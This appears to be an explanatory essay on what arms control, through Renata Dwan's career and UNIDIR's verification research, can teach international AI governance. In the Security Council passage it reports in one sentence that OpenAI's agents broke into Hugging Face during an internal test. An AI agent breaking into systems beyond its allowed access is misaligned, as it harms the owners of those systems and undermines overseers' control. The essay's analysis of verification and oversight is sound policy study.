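# Renata Dwan on what arms control can teach the governance of AI and emerging technologies

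## Renata Dwan's career and the basic terms of arms control

Renata Dwan is an Irish specialist in international security. From 2018 to 2020 she directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous UN body in Geneva that studies weapons and the agreements that limit them. She later advised the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and in that role led support for the drafting of the Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation, including on AI, that UN member states adopted in September 2024. Her public statements cover both weapons diplomacy and AI governance, so they are a reasonable place to start asking how much AI governance can learn from arms control.

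That question has recently become more practical. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but offered few details. Such a slowdown would probably require agreement between governments, and arms control is the obvious precedent. One view is that arms control is a usable model for AI, because governments that distrusted each other have still managed to limit dangerous technology. The other is that the comparison is misleading, because private firms build AI, mostly for civilian purposes, and inspectors have much less to count with software than with missiles.

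### From peacekeeping to disarmament

Dwan came to arms control late. After a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, she was deputy director of the European security programme at the EastWest Institute in Budapest from 1997 to 1999. She then headed the programme on armed conflict and conflict management at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) until 2005. These dates come from *Ms. Renata Dwan of Ireland*, the United Nations notice of her appointment to UNIDIR. SIPRI is best known for its figures on arms sales and military spending, but she researched policing in peace operations there. She told the University of Oxford's *Life After DPIR* in an interview that this work led to a secondment to the European Union in 2002. She spent almost two years helping to plan and set up the EU's first crisis management operation, in Bosnia.

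She joined the UN in 2005 and worked on peace operations for about 13 years, including spells in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Mali and Syria. In 2015 and 2016 she led the team that carried out Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's reform of peace operations. Her last post before Geneva was chief of policy and best practices for the departments that run peacekeeping and support it in the field. That job included some work on technology; according to the Doha Forum's *Dr. Renata Dwan*, she helped to drive a dialogue on its responsible use in peace operations. None of these posts was specifically in arms control. Her expertise is in how large numbers of governments reach and carry out decisions, and her remarks on weapons and AI are mostly about process.

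She took over UNIDIR in March 2018 and left in 2020. By March 2021 she was deputy director and senior executive officer of Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, where she oversaw the research agenda and 12 programme teams, according to TRENDS Research's *Renata Dwan*. By May 2024 she was special adviser to the technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, a post she still held that December. Her published biographies don't give start or end dates for either the Chatham House post or the advisory one.

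Her current position is also a little uncertain. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's undated biography, *Renata Dwan*, lists her as a non-resident fellow there and a senior consulting fellow at Chatham House. It doesn't mention her work for the technology envoy, so it may be out of date.

### What UNIDIR does

UNIDIR prepares the people who take part in disarmament talks and debates, but it cannot negotiate, vote or inspect anything itself. Governments negotiate, mainly in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body with a mandate to draw up binding agreements. In New York, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly debates disarmament and international security. Dwan summed up UNIDIR's functions for the First Committee as knowledge, ideas, dialogue and advice, according to the UN's official record, *First Committee 23rd meeting* (2018).

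The UN's talks on weapons in outer space illustrate how this works. When member states want to explore a technical subject before deciding whether to negotiate on it, the General Assembly can set up a group of governmental experts. States nominate candidates, the Secretary-General picks around 25 of them, and the group reports back to the Assembly. UNIDIR gave the group on space technical support, published dossiers on space security, and ran an annual conference where officials could question engineers and companies. One country blocked the group's final report in 2019. Dwan argued in SpaceWatch.Global's *#SpaceWatchGL Interviews* (2019) that the work was still possibly the best foundation in years for further talks, because officials from Russia, China, the United States and India had spent weeks on the actual obstacles. Her own institute had supported the process, which is a reason to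 discount her view somewhat, but the reason she gave was concrete.

UNIDIR has no vote, but it matters to governments partly because many of them lack experts of their own. Gillian Bird of Australia, who chaired the UN Disarmament Commission in 2018, told the First Committee that its New York discussions lacked specific technical expertise on outer space. UNIDIR tries to fill such gaps with primers, which are short introductions to a new subject. It issued several before the 2018 talks on lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator), including one on artificial intelligence. In the United Nations' *First Committee 10th meeting* (2018), Dwan explained that the primers set out the issues and help states frame the problem but do not offer solutions. This role is modest, though whoever frames a problem has some influence over which answers come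 up.

The other reason is deadlock. Michael Møller, then Secretary-General of the Conference on Disarmament, told the same meeting that disarmament institutions had fallen into political inertia around the turn of the century. In 2018 the Conference could not even agree on a programme of work. When negotiations cannot start, research and informal talks may be the only work that continues.

The Middle East is the clearest case. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted a resolution calling for a zone there free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement in October 2018, Indonesia complained that more than two decades had brought no progress, that states had not carried out a 2010 action plan, and that the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had opposed new steps in 2015. UNIDIR ran a research project on the zone,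 and Dwan discussed its background in wmd-free.me's *In The Zone* (2021), a podcast that Anahita Parsa and Paul Ingram released on 8 March, International Women's Day. According to the published summary, she stressed that every side in the region needs to reflect on its own situation and on how conflict has left the others, and she also talked about gender and diversity of representation in disarmament. The summary doesn't mention AI, but the episode gives an example of the patient, preliminary work that she thought an institute like hers could do while a treaty was out of reach.

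The effect of all this is hard to measure. Møller called UNIDIR a vital source of knowledge and ideas, but he was a colleague urging states to fund it. An independent assessment that the General Assembly had requested was less favorable. Dwan reported its conclusions that the institute was less visible than it could be and needed a more transparent and forward-looking research agenda.

UNIDIR's funding also limits its autonomy. In 2018 voluntary funds made up 91 per cent of its income, five states supplied three quarters of all contributions, and donors tied most of the money to particular projects and periods. This gives a few governments considerable say over which subjects UNIDIR studies, though it does not show that donors shaped the findings. A similar institute for AI would face the same difficulty.

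### The basic terms

Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession, deployment or use of weapons. One example is New START, which expired on 5 February 2026 and was the last agreement that capped American and Russian nuclear weapons. Both countries kept large arsenals under it. Disarmament means reducing or eliminating weapons. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, for example, obliges its members to destroy their stocks.

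The distinction between the two is less clear in practice. Pearls and Irritations' *The world is drifting towards a new nuclear arms race* credits treaties with reducing the world's nuclear weapons from over 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,200. But many of the retired weapons remain in storage, and according to the article, Russia and the United States could use them to double their arsenals within one to two years.

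A treaty is a written agreement that binds its member states under international law. In the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, the states of Latin America and the Caribbean agreed to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, and 33 of them now belong to the agency that oversees the treaty. A norm is a shared expectation of conduct that need not be legally binding. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration had no legal force, but in 2018 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, asked every nuclear-armed state to reaffirm it. Even legally binding rules are sometimes broken. Møller reminded the First Committee that attackers had used chemical weapons with impunity that year, despite the ban.

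Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitments, through inspections, monitoring or checked declarations. For instance, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants to check that states which have renounced nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of misreading another state, usually without limiting weapons. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, so that the two governments could reach each other quickly.

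Dual-use technology has both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) uses. Early in the twentieth century, German chemists learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. The process promised cheap fertiliser, but during the First World War it also supplied the explosives industry. In 2018 Gill, who then ran the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation, warned the First Committee that digital technologies with many civilian applications can also strengthen existing weapons and create new military capabilities.

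Dwan told SpaceWatch.Global that states traditionally start with dialogue to build trust and confidence. They settle which issues are under discussion, work through technical specifications and consider different scenarios, with the aim of agreeing on arrangements for verification, monitoring and compliance. She added that this takes a long time, and that states hesitate to accept limits while a technology is still developing. She was talking about space, but this hesitation looks like at least as serious a problem for AI.

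### Her recorded statements on technology and governance

In order of date, these are the main public occasions:

- 17 October 2018, First Committee: private firms should help to define problems and think about regulation, but decisions will probably stay with governments.
- 30 October 2018, First Committee: UNIDIR publishes primers, some of them on AI and autonomous weapons, so that all states can take an informed part in negotiations.
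- Between 2018 and 2020, undated University of Oxford interview: technology is changing faster than policy can respond, while ideas about security have changed relatively little.
- 21 May 2019, press remarks in Geneva: new technologies that blur the line between offence and defence are helping to erode arms control, according to The Daily Star's *Risk of nuke war now highest since WW2*.
- July 2019, SpaceWatch.Global interview: universal agreement on one overarching space treaty is unlikely, so states could try several instruments, including rules on behaviour.
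- 8 March 2021, wmd-free.me podcast: all sides in the Middle East need to reflect on their own and each other's situations.
- Probably June 2021, Chatham House webinar, as chair: regulation has difficulty keeping up with the pace of technology.
- 30 May 2024, panel in Geneva: international agreements on technology are moving towards non-binding texts with regular reviews, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact process* (2024).
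- 11 December 2024, interview in CNN's *UN adviser on navigating the risks of AI* (2024): AI is a global technology, so its governance must be global, and the UN needs to work much more closely with technology companies.

Seven of these nine are available in print in her own words. The exceptions are the 2019 press remarks, which became public through a Reuters report, and the podcast, whose written summary paraphrases her. The seven are not equally reliable. Both UN records are official transcripts, while CNN edited its interview for length and clarity. The Digital Watch transcript was produced by software and in places runs the moderator's words together with hers, so its exact phrasing deserves little weight. She chaired the Chatham House webinar and mostly put questions to a minister and three panellists, and those questions are weak evidence of her own views.

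In August 2019, while Dwan was director, UNIDIR held a day of talks in Geneva on what AI, quantum computing, blockchain and connected devices mean for arms control. Project Ploughshares' *3 Key Takeaways from the Innovations Dialogue* describes the event. The talks show what the institute was focusing on under her leadership, but they are not a statement of her views.

Dwan also held an institutional post on each of these occasions. In 2024, when she spoke most directly about AI, she was explaining a text that her office was helping to draft or had just seen adopted. So when she argued for an annual policy dialogue on AI, she was partly presenting an official proposal. It may well be her own opinion too, but we can't distinguish her views from her office's using the record.

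Her latest dated remarks are from December 2024. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which she had argued for, first met in Geneva in July 2026. She has no recorded view on how it went or on the slowdown that Amodei proposed.

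## The limits of agreements between states when private firms lead

Only governments can join an arms control treaty, and it applies to a company only if the company's own government passes a law to implement it. This is called a state-centric regime, and it suits weapons that governments own. AI is harder to govern this way because a few private firms decide what to build, and they usually understand their systems better than the officials who would regulate them. Dwan has not addressed this whole problem in any recorded statement, but she discussed parts of it in 2018, 2019 and 2024.

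### What she wanted from companies in 2018

Dwan's statement to the First Committee on 17 October 2018 concerned partnerships, the subject of the last chapter of Secretary-General António Guterres's new Agenda for Disarmament. According to the United Nations record, she complained that governments had talked about partnerships for years but had made "relatively limited progress" in bringing experts, industry and civil society into UN disarmament meetings.

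She divided the work of those meetings into stages: gathering information, framing the problem, taking a decision, communicating it, implementing it, and monitoring and evaluating the results. She expected governments to keep the decision for themselves, but she saw a role for outsiders at every other stage and said that governments "desperately need" them at the later ones.

Dwan wanted companies to do more than attend meetings. They could supply scenarios, help define the issues, and suggest new kinds of regulation, such as industry standards or transparency arrangements. She gave the example of hypersonic missiles, whose risks governments can't assess without talking to defence manufacturers and aeronautical engineers. She also quoted Ronit Langer, a student of synthetic biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had told a meeting in Geneva that 95 per cent of what it was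 discussing was past technology. Governments had so far held sessions with industry by invitation, and Dwan proposed regular contact instead, perhaps through annual workshops or quarterly meetings.

This is a sensible division of labour, but Dwan didn't address a weakness in it. A company that helps to define a problem and later helps to monitor the solution has a lot of influence over the decision, even though it formally has no part in making it. That matters more for AI than for missiles, since governments are the main customers for missiles and can stop buying from a manufacturer.

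### The 2019 remarks and Dudin's reply

Seven months later, on 21 May 2019, Dwan described the erosion of arms control at a breakfast briefing for reporters, listed in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2019) as "Why Arms Control Matters Today". According to Reuters' *Risk of nuclear war now highest since WW2*, she said that every nuclear-armed state was modernising its arsenal and that competition between China and the United States was changing the arms control landscape. She said the traditional arrangements were also being eroded by new types of war, with more armed groups and "private sector forces", and by technologies that blurred the line between offence and defence.

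Dwan did not explain the mechanisms, at least in the published report, but they are fairly easy to supply. A treaty that caps two arsenals does not limit a third. An armed group takes no part in the negotiations and has no ministry to inspect. A limit on offensive weapons is hard to write when the same equipment also has peaceful uses, as with a satellite that can approach another to repair it or to damage it. Two months later, Dwan told SpaceWatch.Global that governments were struggling with this kind of operation in orbit.

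The "private sector forces" in Dwan's 2019 remarks were probably military contractors, not technology companies. The phrase is a paraphrase by Reuters, which put it next to armed groups when describing new types of war and mentioned new technologies separately. Dwan had also previously worked in peace operations, where armed contractors are a familiar problem. States have been trying to regulate these contractors through a separate process, and Mosidze (2025) analysed the fifth draft of a UN instrument on them in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*. The remarks are therefore poor evidence that Dwan blamed technology companies for the decline of arms control.

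The headlines focused on another claim, that the risk of nuclear weapons being used was higher than at any time since the Second World War. Sam Dudin, a nuclear policy researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, disputed this in *Risk of Nuclear Weapons Use Still Lower Than During Cold War*. He accepted that the risk had risen in recent years, but listed five periods when he thought it was higher: the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983.

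During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles that a pilot could physically have fired without the president's permission. On 27 October 1962, the commander of a Soviet submarine, under attack from practice depth charges and out of contact with Moscow, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. His second-in-command talked him out of it. In 1969, the Soviet Union sounded out foreign governments about a pre-emptive nuclear strike on China, and by mid-October Mao Zedong and the central leadership had fled Beijing.

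Dwan's claim covered every moment since 1945, so a single worse moment refutes it, and the Cuban missile crisis was almost certainly worse. Dudin disputed nothing else and repeated her list of causes without challenging it. Her account of erosion doesn't depend on that claim, and the expiry of New START in February 2026 fits her account rather well.

### Her 2024 view of technology companies

In her most direct comments on AI companies, Dwan told CNN in December 2024 that building societies' capacity to use AI for good "requires working with tech companies to a much closer extent" than bodies like the UN are perhaps used to. She said it also requires governments to "address market limits" so as to direct AI in the public interest.

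Dwan didn't define what she meant by market limits. Most of the interview concerned countries that lack training data, AI products or the energy for data centres, so she probably meant that companies will not serve people and purposes that are unprofitable. Arms control has little to offer on this problem of supply, because its instruments are made to restrain. She called international work on keeping the most advanced models safe and under human control "really critical", but she named no law, fund or institution that would correct the market.

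Her two requirements can also conflict. A government that relies on a company for expertise is in a weak position to regulate it. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a paper written for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, puts it bluntly: "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes." The paper also criticises existing frameworks for treating the private sector as unified when in practice it is not. Dwan had made a similar point in 2018, when she said that the Secretary-General's agenda lumped very different groups together in one chapter, despite great divisions within each.

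### Companies in UN security talks

The UN has since moved partly in the direction she described. UNIDIR now has a Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics and a framework of responsible industry behaviour for military AI. At UNIDIR's 2025 conference in Geneva, its co-deputy head, Gosia Loy, said it was "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community in AI security frameworks from the outset, according to Global Issues' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’*.

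Some executives at that conference were less sure how much this would achieve. Arnaud Valli of Comand AI pointed out that his firm also seeks profit. David Sully, who runs the London company Advai, said that many developers want their systems to be fair, secure and robust but have no road map for making them so. A company can therefore endorse such principles in good faith without having specific requirements to meet.

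The Security Council did not hold its first formal meeting on AI until July 2023, and its second followed in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes how the Council and the General Assembly heard from industry as well as government officials in September 2025.

On 23 September 2026, Altman briefed the UN Security Council in person at a meeting France convened. Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also spoke. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test two months earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable and said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay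 under human control. He asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and belong with democratic processes and accountable governments, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). His position is close to Dwan's 2018 scheme, in which companies supply information and help frame the problem while governments decide.

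The governments disagreed on what to do. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were right and that his country would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology blocs and said every country should be free to choose its own AI, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

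A briefing also requires very little of a company. Two days before the meeting, Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies had called on governments to band together but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" to UN discussions of AI. However, figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sit on a commission that the UN's telecommunication agency launched in July 2026. At its first meeting, the commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI, but taking part in it falls far short of accepting an obligation.

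### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private industry

Defenders of state-centric regimes have a good answer to all this, which is that one of them already governs a large private industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans an entire class of weapons, and to enforce the ban it also covers commercial plants that make plastics, pesticides and medicines. Dwan has no recorded view on whether it is a model for AI. The main steps are these:

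1. **Definition.** The treaty bans toxic chemicals and their ingredients unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. A newly invented chemical therefore falls under the ban as soon as someone makes it for a weapon.
2. **National law.** Article VII obliges each member state to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids to states, with criminal penalties. The state also sets up a national authority to deal with companies and with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.
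3. **Declarations.** Three lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by danger and commercial use. A company above the threshold for its chemicals reports to its government, which makes annual declarations to The Hague. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that now goes into plastics, is on the third list, where the threshold is 30 tonnes a year.
4. **Inspections.** International inspectors visit declared plants to compare them with the declarations. Sites that make more than 200 tonnes of third-list chemicals a year are liable to inspection, and the treaty has rules to protect trade secrets. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.
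5. **Trade.** Members may not sell chemicals on the first two lists to countries outside the treaty. This gave companies a commercial reason to want their governments inside, and the American chemical industry lobbied the Senate to ratify.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can bind companies that never signed it. But chemical companies also advised the negotiators and let governments practise inspections at their plants, which is roughly the role Dwan wanted industry to play. The treaty's worst failure was a government's use of chemical weapons in Syria.

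### Whether the same route could reach AI firms

AI should be easier to oversee than chemicals in one respect, because fewer companies are involved. Chemical inspectors have thousands of plants to consider, whereas Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few AI companies and their host governments can slow AI development. But those few governments have to join. A treaty without the United States would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, and Kratsios's statement suggests that Washington is not close to accepting a treaty.

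Access to technology could induce other countries to take part, much as access to trade did for chemicals. In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum might attract countries that have no frontier laboratory, but it seems unlikely to attract China, given what Fu said about blocs. The proposal also depends on Washington wanting to lead.

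Governments would also need to decide what to list in the schedules. A chemical can be identified by its formula and measured in tonnes. An AI model could be listed by the amount of computing used to train it or by its results on tests for dangerous abilities. Altman's common testing standards would help with the tests, but computing thresholds would need frequent revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Whether inspectors could verify such declarations is a separate problem.

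National authorities would need the legal power to demand a company's records and enter its premises, and staff who understand what they find. Oweke considers the gap in expertise between companies and public bodies a serious obstacle. Money and secondments could narrow it, though probably not quickly.

The capability may not stay with a few firms for long. Clingendael Spectator's *New technologies and armament* argues that important developments now take place in companies and universities in a growing number of countries. China is also urging other countries to promote open-source models. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it, whereas a chemical plant stays in one place, so declarations and inspections would have to take effect before release.

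The most important difference is commercial. Hardly any chemical companies sold chemical weapons, so the ban left their main products alone and required little of them beyond paperwork and occasional visits. How closely AI resembles this case depends on what governments want to prohibit. Amodei asked the Council for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, and such a ban would leave nearly all of Anthropic's business untouched. The chemical precedent is quite strong for that kind of ban but much weaker for a general slowdown, which would require companies to hold back the products they compete to sell.

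## Verification and the dual-use problem

On 30 October 2018, Dwan told the First Committee that UNIDIR had been "turning verification on its head" over the past year. According to the United Nations record, she meant two proposals, deferred verification and verifying the absence of nuclear weapons. Both try to get around governments' refusal to let foreign inspectors examine their nuclear weapons. Governments refuse because an examination could reveal how the weapons work and where they are. AI developers also have secrets to protect, so the two proposals are a good test of how much AI governance can learn from nuclear verification.

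Neither idea began with Dwan. Pavel Podvig, a UNIDIR physicist who specialises in Russian nuclear forces, presented the report on deferred verification in Geneva on 8 December 2017, three months before she took over, according to the notice for his talk, *Verifiable declarations of fissile material stocks* (2017). Podvig, Snyder and Wan published the study of absence, *Evidence of absence* (2018), during her tenure, and in it they thank both Dwan and her predecessor, Jarmo Sareva. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025) lists two more UNIDIR studies in this line, from 2019 and 2020. Dwan was presenting her researchers' work to governments, and her remarks don't go into the details.

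### Deferred verification

UNIDIR's *Deferred Verification* (2017), by Podvig and Joseph Rodgers, concerns a proposed treaty to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. These fissile materials are the explosive ingredients of a nuclear bomb. The world had about 1,800 tonnes of them, and Russia and the United States held about 86 per cent. A ban on new production would leave these stocks in place, so many governments want the treaty to cover them too. Others object, partly because nobody knows how to verify what is inside working weapons.

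Inspectors normally compare a state's records with what they can measure, and the two rarely match. The United States measured 95.4 tonnes of plutonium, 2.4 tonnes less than its records implied. Britain found that its stock of highly enriched uranium was 0.22 tonnes larger than it expected. Poor early record-keeping explains much of the mismatch, and material lost in waste is hard to measure. But weapons can be counted, and their owner probably knows the plutonium content of each to the gram. Podvig and Rodgers concluded that inspectors could leave the weapons uninspected for now without making the accounts any less accurate, as long as the state truthfully declares the amount of material in them.

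The method has five steps:

1. The state divides its nuclear complex in two. A closed segment holds weapons, their components and any other material that it wants to keep out of sight. An open segment holds everything else, including every plant that could produce new material.
2. The state declares the exact amount in the closed segment and its best estimate for the open one.
3. Inspectors check the open segment. They measure stocks, read production records and take samples from old reactors to estimate how much plutonium these made.
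4. Material may leave the closed segment but none may enter. The state first converts it into a form that gives away no weapon secrets, and inspectors then measure it.
5. Once the closed segment is empty, inspectors go in. The total that they have measured on its way out should equal the original declaration.

In an example with invented figures, a state's records imply that it should have 80 tonnes of plutonium. It declares 50 tonnes in the closed segment, and inspectors measure 29.5 tonnes in the open one, which leaves half a tonne unexplained. Over twenty years the state converts and releases 20 of those 50 tonnes, so 30 should remain. Later it releases those 30 tonnes and opens its weapon sites, and inspectors verify the decades-old declaration by finding no plutonium left there.

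Suppose instead that the closed segment held 55 tonnes. The state would have had to falsify its production records to hide the other five, and samples from the reactors might expose that. If they didn't, the five tonnes would still be there when inspectors finally entered, unless the state had moved them. A smaller lie would be harder to catch. Half a tonne could pass as ordinary accounting error, yet it would be enough for about 60 bombs at the International Atomic Energy Agency's working figure of 8 kilograms each.

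The delay is the main weakness. UNIDIR argues that a state would gain little by understating its stock, since the extra material would inevitably be discovered at the end of the process. But the process may never be completed, and the state would have the extra material in the meantime. Verification took a long time even in South Africa, a small and cooperative case. The country had made about 990 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and had already dismantled its weapons when it opened its records in 1991. The agency found the declared amount consistent with those records in 1993, but didn't certify the country as free of undeclared material until 2010.

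### Verifying absence

The measurements inspectors need to confirm that an object is a real warhead could reveal its design. Inspectors can examine an object much more intrusively when confirming that it is not a warhead, because it contains no weapon secrets. Podvig and colleagues based their method on this difference. It would suit a government that has withdrawn its weapons from a base, a territory or a type of missile and wants to convince others that it has.

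Most of the procedure comes from New START, which allowed up to ten inspections a year at missile, submarine and bomber bases. Once inspectors named a base, the host had an hour to stop moving missiles and any vehicle large enough to carry one. The inspectors then chose one launcher and counted the warheads on its missile. If the host said an object on the missile was not nuclear, the inspectors could hold a neutron detector near it, because plutonium emits neutrons. The object passed if the reading stayed within a threshold of the average natural background count plus four times its square root. For example, a background of 100 counts would give a threshold of 140.

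Confirming that a whole base holds no nuclear weapons would take more work. Inspectors would search storage rooms for anything big enough to hold a warhead. They would also look for the guards, alarms and maintenance equipment that nuclear weapons need, and check that any converted bombers could no longer carry such weapons.

Some weapons could still go undetected. Bombs that contain only enriched uranium emit too few neutrons for the New START detector, so inspectors would need other instruments. A host could also drive a few warheads away before inspectors arrived, since they are small. One Soviet estimate put the W76, an American submarine warhead, at about 92 kilograms. Podvig and colleagues reply that the host would have to do this before every inspection and look after the weapons somewhere else, with a growing risk of discovery. This argument is convincing for a large stockpile but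 less so for a handful of bombs.

UNIDIR later tested the method in the field in March 2023, at a former air-defence site near Menzingen, Switzerland, with Swiss hosts who were not trying to cheat. The instruments confirmed that an empty container was empty and registered an anomaly at one that held depleted uranium, according to Open Nuclear Network (2023), which supplied satellite images for the test.

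Dwan moderated a panel on the absence study at the UN on 18 October 2018. Podvig said there that checking for deployed weapons was possible and that "we are already doing it", according to the UN disarmament office's *"Evidence of Absence" panelists describe new verification methods for supporting nuclear disarmament* (2018). Those checks have since stopped. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and both Russia and the United States stopped inspections and data exchanges while promising to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty then expired without a replacement. Its inspection methods had worked, but they couldn't preserve the agreement once relations between the two governments had collapsed. Better technical tools for verifying AI agreements wouldn't solve that problem either.

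### Verification without a treaty

UNIDIR's more recent work considers verification in the absence of treaties. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) proposes "demonstrative verification", in which a state proves on its own that it is keeping a promise. The state publishes a protocol in advance and relies on evidence that anyone can check, such as commercial satellite images.

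In their main example, a state has 300 missile silos and promises to load no more than 100. It wants to show that 200 are empty without saying which. It writes a secret numbered list of the empty silos, adds a long random number to each entry, and publishes a hash of each entry, which is a code computed from the entry's text. Anyone who later sees the text can recompute the code, but working back from the code to the text is practically impossible. Publishing the hashes therefore commits the state to its list without revealing it.

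Every six months, two entries are selected using a random number from a public source. One candidate for that source is a Chilean service that draws partly on earthquake signals. The state reveals the two entries, and outsiders check them against the published hashes. The same random number determines which of the two silos the state must open for the satellites.

The odds of detection depend on how the state cheats. If it had loaded 150 silos, only 150 would be empty, and 50 of the 200 entries would have to be false. If those 50 entries were loaded silos, each demonstration would have a one in four chance of landing on one, and ten demonstrations would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the state could instead list 50 empty silos twice. A single draw of two entries would then expose a duplicate only about once in 400 times, which Patton and Podvig acknowledge is a small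 chance. Their plan to select the silo a day ahead also looks generous, because they estimate that a crew needs several hours to remove the warheads and several more to remove the missile.

These flaws can probably be fixed, for example with larger draws and shorter notice. Patton and Podvig don't claim that the method can replace treaty inspections. The method is attractive because one government can start using it without waiting for anyone else, and an AI company could do the same.

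### What an inspector could count in AI

Dwan has no recorded position on how to verify limits on AI. Her 2018 remarks on verification were about nuclear weapons, and the case for applying nuclear verification methods to AI has to rest on other people's arguments.

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers stored in computer files. The developer produces them in a training run, which for the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Inspectors can find and count the chips and buildings, but the weights and the purpose of the run are much harder to check.

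| Object | What an inspector could check | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Number on a missile, neutron emissions | A few moved before the visit |
| Fissile material | Mass, once in unclassified form | Amounts within accounting error |
| AI chips | Number, serial numbers, location | Smuggled chips, or misuse between visits |
| Data centres | Size, power supply, cooling | Work spread across many smaller sites |
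| Model weights | Copies that the developer shows | Every other copy |
| Purpose of a training run | Code, data and logs, with the developer's consent | A false description, or later retraining |

Deferred verification transfers badly to AI. It works for plutonium because the material is scarce and nobody can copy it. If the state adds nothing to the closed segment, the amount inside can only fall, and inspectors can measure whatever comes out. But a chip looks the same after training a forbidden model, and copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors who stayed out of a laboratory for twenty years could not reconstruct what it had done from what it later released.

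The hashed list is more promising. A laboratory could publish hashes of its training logs as it wrote them and reveal randomly chosen entries later. It could not then change the logs after a complaint. But it could still have written false logs to begin with, just as a state could put loaded silos on its list, so inspectors would need some independent check on the hardware.

The arms control practice of verifying absence carries over only partly to AI. Nobody can show that a country has no copy of a particular model, because the files fit on ordinary storage drives and emit nothing detectable. But a model needs chips and electricity to be of much use, roughly as a warhead needs guards and maintenance. Inspectors could plausibly establish that a site has no large cluster of AI chips. They would have much more trouble ruling out a small model that runs on a few machines.

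Governments would also have to agree on what they were counting. Definitions were already a problem at UNIDIR's Innovations Dialogue in 2019. "Artificial intelligence" covers spam filters as well as missile guidance, so a ban would be meaningless without a narrower definition. New START, by contrast, defined a deployed missile, and its inspectors could apply that definition by looking into a silo.

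### Secrecy and dual use

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why better inspections don't always make agreements easier. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to be sure the rival isn't cheating, but the rival will refuse inspections that would leave it open to attack. An agreement is possible only when some level of monitoring would catch a serious violation without endangering either side. Often there is no such level, and both sides keep arming even though they would prefer not to.

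UNIDIR's proposals can be understood as attempts to create such a level. Under deferred verification, inspectors check a total weight instead of looking inside the warhead. With the hashed list, they see one empty silo at a time instead of a map of the loaded ones. AI needs similar inventions, and the risk from disclosure is arguably worse. A rival that learns where a missile is gains an advantage if there is a war, while one that learns a training method or copies a model's weights gains the capability immediately.

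Dual use makes this harder. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe distinguished two features of a technology: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to see more to catch a violation when the uses look alike, and each inspection exposes more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is deeply embedded. Restraint is hardest when a technology has both problems, and in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter think AI plainly does. They add that the danger depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions it may shape.

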